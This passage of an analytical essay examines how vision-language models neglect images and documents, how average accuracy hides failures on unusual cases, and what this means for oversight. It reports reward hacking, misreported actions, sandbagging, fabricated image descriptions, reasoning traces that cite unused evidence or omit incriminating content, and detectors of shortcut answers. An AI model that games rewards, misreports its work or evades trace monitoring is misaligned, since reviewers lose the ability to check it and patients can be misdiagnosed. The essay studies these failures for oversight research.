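The black images also reveal a weakness in SIVA-RL. If a model answers "normal" from habit, swapping patches won't change the answer, so the score won't drop. SIVA-RL then treats the alteration as irrelevant and trains the model to respond the same way to both images, which may strengthen the neglect of the image that it is meant to correct. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a stable score can come from a language prior and that their scores don't prove grounding, but the training signal doesn't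 distinguish habitual answers from alterations that are actually irrelevant.

Across nine benchmarks, the method averaged 53.9% accuracy at 3 billion parameters, compared with 47.9% for matched GRPO training, and 62.9% at 7 billion, compared with 58.8%. With DAPO, the gains were 3.6 points at 3 billion and 8.2 points at 7 billion. The researchers also added the method's components one at a time at 3 billion parameters with GRPO.

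| Training, 3B model with GRPO | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | 47.9% |
| Plus swapped patches, without using the score drop | 50.4% |
| Plus pushing predictions apart according to the score drop | 51.8% |
| Plus a warm-up period | 52.6% |
| Plus keeping predictions together when the score is stable | 53.9% |

Using the score drop therefore adds a benefit beyond that of altering the images. Tang and colleagues point out that the gain in this setting was larger on benchmarks that depend on vision (7.6 points) than on general ones (4.6). A single counting test, on which the score rose from 55.8% to 75.2%, accounts for that difference. The other three vision benchmarks gained 3.7 points on average, less than the general ones.

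### Documents instead of images

A retrieved document can take the place of the image in these comparisons. If y is a search agent's answer to question q and d is a document, a reward could use

$$\log \pi(y \mid q, d) - \log \pi(y \mid q)$$

Suppose an agent gives 1887 a probability of 5% as the year Hearst went into publishing, and 90% after reading Hearst's article. The log probability rises by ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. If the agent remembered the year and gave it 80% before reading, the rise would be only 0.12, although the article supports the answer equally well. A reward based on this difference would therefore be larger for questions the agent couldn't have answered from memory.

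Documents can also be false. An agent that raises its probability for the answer 1890 from 5% to 90% after reading a planted page depends on its evidence as strongly as if the page were true. Multiplying that difference by a reward for correctness would remove the credit in this case, but the agent would still earn full credit for accepting a true claim from an unreliable page. *EchoSpec*'s altered document collections are closer to the twin plots because they change the right answer. The penalty for needless tool calls applies to a different decision, whether to consult a source at all.

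### Costs and evidence compared

All five methods need an answer key, and none slows down the finished model. They differ in how much work they add to training and, more importantly, in what we can conclude from their tests. For each method, the last column gives the best available comparison with training that lacked its main component.

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra labels | Tests of evidence use | Result against matched training |
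| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructed plots | Generate the plots once | None, the program knows the answers | Twin pairs, gray canvases, captions | +20 points in finding a described point, against training with captions |
| DVRP | Score each response with two altered images | None | 50 cases judged by a model | +4.3 points average accuracy (7B) |
| Vision-SR1 | Answer again from each description | None, but 9,000 filtered examples for a first stage | Shortcut rate, with mixed results | +1.1 points average accuracy (7B) |
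| *Evidence-RL* | Score each answer with four regions hidden | Boxes around objects | Hidden regions, pictures that contradict expectations | +12.6 points average accuracy (9B), +4.4 on FREAK |
| SIVA-RL | Answer with original and altered images, then rescore responses | None | Accuracy on vision benchmarks | +4.1 points average accuracy (7B) |

The main results for DVRP and SIVA-RL are accuracy scores, as are the results for PAPO in these papers. Accuracy is better evidence when the benchmark needs images, but blind training on Geometry3K showed that a model can improve on such a benchmark by getting better at calculation. Vision-SR1 has a separate measure, but its averages are unreliable. *Evidence-RL* has a more convincing result on FREAK, though its advantage over a plain outcome reward is much smaller there than on average.

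The constructed plots show most clearly that a model's use of evidence improved, but they cover the narrowest range. The other methods use questions developers already have, and they improve accuracy on many ordinary benchmarks. The twin plots would also be a good test of those methods, because a model can't solve a pair by calculating better from a guess, writing a longer description or reacting strongly to a damaged image.

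## How average accuracy hides the loss, and what that means for oversight

Accuracy was the main evidence for several of those training methods, but as the two-route example showed, an average can rise while a model gets worse on conflict items. If a share s of the questions are conflict items, and the model is right on a fraction o of the ordinary questions and a fraction c of the conflict items, its overall accuracy is

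$$A = (1-s)\,o + s\,c$$

Suppose training raises accuracy on ordinary questions from 70% to 85% and lowers it on conflict items from 50% to 30%.

| Questions | Before | After | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Conflict items | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Average with 10% conflict items | 68% | 79.5% | +11.5 |
| Average with 50% conflict items | 60% | 57.5% | −2.5 |

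A developer whose benchmark has 10% conflict items sees a large improvement, but a hospital where they make up half the cases gets a worse model. If g is the gain on ordinary questions and ℓ is the loss on conflict items, the average changes by

$$\Delta A = (1-s)\,g - s\,\ell, \qquad \text{which is zero at} \quad s^* = \frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

Here s* is 15/35, or about 43%. The new model has the higher average below that share and the old one has it above.

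Average accuracy could hide even a total failure on conflict items. If these items made up 10% of a benchmark and accuracy on them fell from 50% to zero, average accuracy would drop by only 5 points, and a gain of 5.6 points on the ordinary questions would offset the drop.

The average also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on a conflict item does k times as much harm as any other, the new model does more harm overall than the old one once k exceeds (1 − s)g/(sℓ). With 10% conflict items, a 20-point loss on those items and a 15-point gain on the rest, that threshold is 0.9 × 15/(0.1 × 20), or 6.75. A ratio of seven is plausible when the prior is "normal", because a mistake on a conflict item is then a missed disease, while a mistake on an ordinary scan is a false alarm.

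Reporting the two accuracies separately would reveal the problem, provided the test has enough conflict items. If 10% of a 1,000-question test are conflict items, a fall in accuracy on those 100 questions from 50% to 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points. If only 2% are conflict items, the margin is about 30 points, so the same fall could be due to chance. A developer therefore has to collect conflict items on purpose.

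The percentages in this example are invented, and real results are mixed. In the 400-step training runs, benchmark accuracy hardly changed after step 100, while scores on the twin plots fell. But in the *Evidence-RL* experiments, training on correctness alone raised accuracy on pictures that contradict expectations, while the average over nine benchmarks fell slightly.

### The argument from oversight

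AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and much of it depends on people being able to check what a system does. A weak use of evidence could undermine that checking as follows:

1. People act on a model's answer because they suppose that it rests on the evidence they supplied.
2. Unusual cases are where the prior tends to fail, so an answer that rests on the prior tends to fail there too.
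3. Reviewers who read the reasoning trace may find the evidence cited even though it had no effect on the answer.
4. Average accuracy can rise while answers to unusual cases get worse.

If all of this is true, a developer could test a model, read its reasoning and release it without learning that it fails when people most need it to look at the evidence.

People don't always want an answer based on the evidence supplied, as the cement truck question showed. But it's hard to doubt that they want one when the evidence is a scan, since a patient wants to know about their own liver, not livers in general.

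The claim about unusual cases is true of conflict items by definition, but not every unusual case is a conflict item. A rare disease may be obvious on a scan, and a model that relies on its prior for routine cases may still detect it. The amount of harm depends on the share of conflict items in real use, which is rarely known.

Experiments provide good support for the claim about reviewers. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that leading models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. Traces may also be getting less informative in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, finds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning. That finding concerns misbehaviour rather than the use of evidence, but reviewers rely on the same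 text to check for both.

Reviewers can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on overseeing AI tests whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, and seldom whether the judge found the mistake. A judge who rejects bad solutions because they are badly written will score well on such a test, but will miss bad solutions that are well written. To test whether judges find the mistakes, the researchers assembled five sets of long solutions, in subjects from medicine to the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones.

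The argument holds even if outcome rewards didn't cause the weakness. It applies equally to a model that never learned to use the evidence, so the mixed results on how training affects evidence use don't refute it. But those results weaken the further claim that more outcome training will make oversight steadily harder.

### Supervising the process, and a reply

Some researchers have concluded that developers should reward how a system works instead of what it achieves. Stuhlmüller and Byun of the organisation Ought made an early case for this in a 2022 post. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the safety proposal to Holden Karnofsky, who cited that post and credited the idea mainly to Paul Christiano. The proposal is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

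Advocates of rewarding each step argue that a reward for outcomes reinforces whatever makes the measured outcome look good. For a sufficiently capable system, interfering with the measurement might be easier than doing the work. If people instead approve each step because they understand why it helps, a result that only looks good brings no reward. The approach also suits questions whose outcomes come too late to use in training. For example, a reviewer can check today whether the studies cited in a policy analysis support its claims, without waiting thirty years for the policy's effects.

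The steps a grader approves must be the ones that produce the answer, so reading the trace isn't enough. A system for reading scans might have one part that measures the liver and another that sees only the measurements and decides whether they are normal. The second part couldn't use the scan itself, but it could still ignore the measurements and answer "normal" every time, so someone would have to test each part by changing its input.

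One reply is that better answers may be all that matters where people can check the outcome. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning that it wrote the proof in a form a program can check. If the program accepts the proof, it makes no difference how the model wrote it, and insisting on a particular process would have a downside and no obvious benefit.

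I think that reply is right about proofs and much less convincing about scans, 

because a proof checker examines every answer before anybody relies on it. For scans, a developer checks a sample with known answers, and doctors then use the model on scans whose answers nobody knows yet. The reply then holds only if the sample resembles the later cases. In the example above, it would hold as long as conflict items stayed below 43% of cases and cost about as much as other mistakes.

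Supervising the process can also reduce accuracy. Recchia and colleagues describe how this can happen in debate, a method in which two models argue before a judge. A model may recognize a pattern that it can't put into words, and the training can then favor a less accurate answer that is easier to defend. The same rule would penalize an experienced radiologist for a correct hunch that she couldn't explain.

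### Neglect without intent

Weak use of evidence is easy to confuse with cheating or deception, because all three can produce a confident account of something that never happened. A model cheats when it earns the reward by a route that the task rules out, such as finding a file with the answers, and it deceives when it leads somebody to believe something it has reason to think is false. But a model can neglect its evidence without intending to. In the two-route calculation, training makes the evidence route rarer because the other route succeeds more often, and this can happen even if the model doesn't represent the user, the grader or the fact that its answer is unsupported.

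Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, measures cheating and false reports separately. During reinforcement learning, one classifier checked for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. Such attempts earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Another classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes on a shared set of tasks for final reports that contradicted what the model did.

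A model that answered "normal" to every scan would probably pass both checks, because it would use nothing outside the task and report no action that it hadn't taken. So low rates of cheating aren't evidence that a model reads its inputs, and a model can score poorly on a blind test without lying.

One of OpenAI's tests falls between these categories. It gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lists the test under deception, but it measures disclosure. A model can pass by answering from memory and saying so. If it doesn't mention the broken tool, it fails, whether it hid the problem or never registered it.

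### Do leading models neglect images?

Most of the training experiments used open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading models. The two-route calculation doesn't show whether the results apply to those larger models, because a more capable model reads images better, which favors using the evidence, but also knows more, which favors using the prior.

Asadi and colleagues tested finished models from several companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without an image. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. When the researchers added instructions like those commonly used in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

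The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model invented diseases more often in total, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a photograph of a patient's skin fails to upload, the patient could still receive a cancer diagnosis.

These results show that the models often failed to notice missing evidence. They don't show that the models ignore an image when they have one. Accuracy with and without images is more informative on that point. The table gives both for two generations of Gemini, along with the chance-corrected blind retention defined earlier, calculated here from the paper's counts. (A value of 1 would mean that the model does as well without images as with them.)

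| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without images | Retention | Gemini 3 Pro, with and without images | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 68.0%, 49.6% | 0.57 | 81.0%, 44.6% | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.9%, 49.2% | 0.64 | 77.8%, 37.9% | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 63.5%, 44.9% | 0.57 | 68.8%, 32.1% | 0.25 |

The newer model did better with images and worse without them on all three benchmarks. Its scores without images may have fallen partly because it pointed out the missing image more often, which would count as a wrong answer. Either way, the comparison doesn't support the idea that leading models are increasingly answering without using the images. It also conflicts with the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images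 and gained 39.9 points with them.

There is more direct evidence that these models use images. The clean-up by Asadi and colleagues, described earlier, left 428 MMMU-Pro questions that GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models had all failed without the image. With the images, the three models got between 67.1% and 72.8% of those right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the questions left after the same clean-up, so the models' use of images varies a great deal by subject.

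Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that models learn to ignore images because relying on prior knowledge is the shortest way to a correct answer. They compared finished models rather than stages of training, so the results can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

Newer models have replaced all of these. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs", a failure similar to describing an image that isn't there. In the audit behind this finding, another Claude model probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge model scored the results. Anthropic cautions that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A reward that doesn't penalize wrong answers would produce this pattern,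 but so could other changes in training.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged mistakes. This result concerns whether the model's statements are true, and a model can produce true statements from memory. The card's vision tests combine images with disallowed requests and measure whether the response is safe, so a model could pass by refusing based on the wording alone.

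These results, together with the closed models' greater resistance to false captions, suggest that the leading models use evidence better than the small open ones. But an average shows only general improvement, so a hospital would still need to test the model on its own unusual cases.

### Detecting neglect in a single answer

A hospital would also want to know whether a particular answer is based on the scan. One approach is to ask the question again without the image and compare the two answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label responses as image-based or not, then tests whether the model's internal activity predicts the label. The paper treats the label as a proxy because nobody can directly observe whether a response used the image it was given. The proxy has the same weakness as the test with shuffled images. A correct reading of a healthy scan looks the same as a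 guess of "normal", so a detector might learn to recognise typical cases instead of answers that ignored the image.

Asadi and colleagues propose that medical systems include a supervising program that checks each answer against the one the model gives without the image. They report that, in a companion study of heart-imaging models, this check reduced descriptions of missing images to zero and preserved diagnostic accuracy.

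Another approach looks at when the model settles on its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, reasoned that a model that takes a shortcut will be sure of its answer before it has done the work. They split a reasoning trace into steps, and after each step they made the model stop and begin its answer. They then measured how concentrated its probabilities were for the next token:

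$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

C is the entropy with its sign reversed, so values closer to zero mean more confidence. With four possible answers, C is −1.39 if all are equally likely and −0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The method adds up C over the whole trace, and a high total suggests that the model committed early.

The researchers created three kinds of shortcut in mathematics and code. In the first, the prompt gives the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In the second, the model trains with GRPO on problems that contain the answer in an unmarked place, such as the question number. In the third, it trains with a faulty checker that accepts, for example, any number divisible by 5. A response counts as a shortcut if it passes with the hint or faulty checker but fails without it.

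The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's F1 scores, which combine the share of shortcuts found with the share of alarms that are correct. The trace monitor is GPT-4o reading the reasoning. TRACE is an earlier method that repeatedly samples answers from unfinished reasoning.

| Task and shortcut | Trace monitor | TRACE | Early confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
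| Mathematics, hidden answer | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden answer | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Early confidence worked much better than reading the trace in five of the six cases, and it took at most about a tenth of the time TRACE needed. It worked best on shortcuts the model had learned in training. None of the methods helped much with the professor's hint in code. If half the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would score 0.67.

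The researchers also asked the models how confident they were. In 8 of 12 comparisons, the models tended to report less confidence in shortcut answers than in others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues interpret this as sandbagging, or deliberately understating one's abilities. But a model that follows a hint on a problem it can't solve has good reason to be unsure, so honest doubt would produce the same pattern, and evidence that the model took a shortcut doesn't show that it was being deceptive.

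All three models in the study had 3 or 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved an image or a document. With a scan, early confidence could mean that the model detected the fracture immediately. Measuring confidence again with a blank image would help test this, because if the model is just as confident, its confidence didn't come from the scan. The method also assumes that hard problems require written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, so early confidence may become common even in answers based on the evidence.
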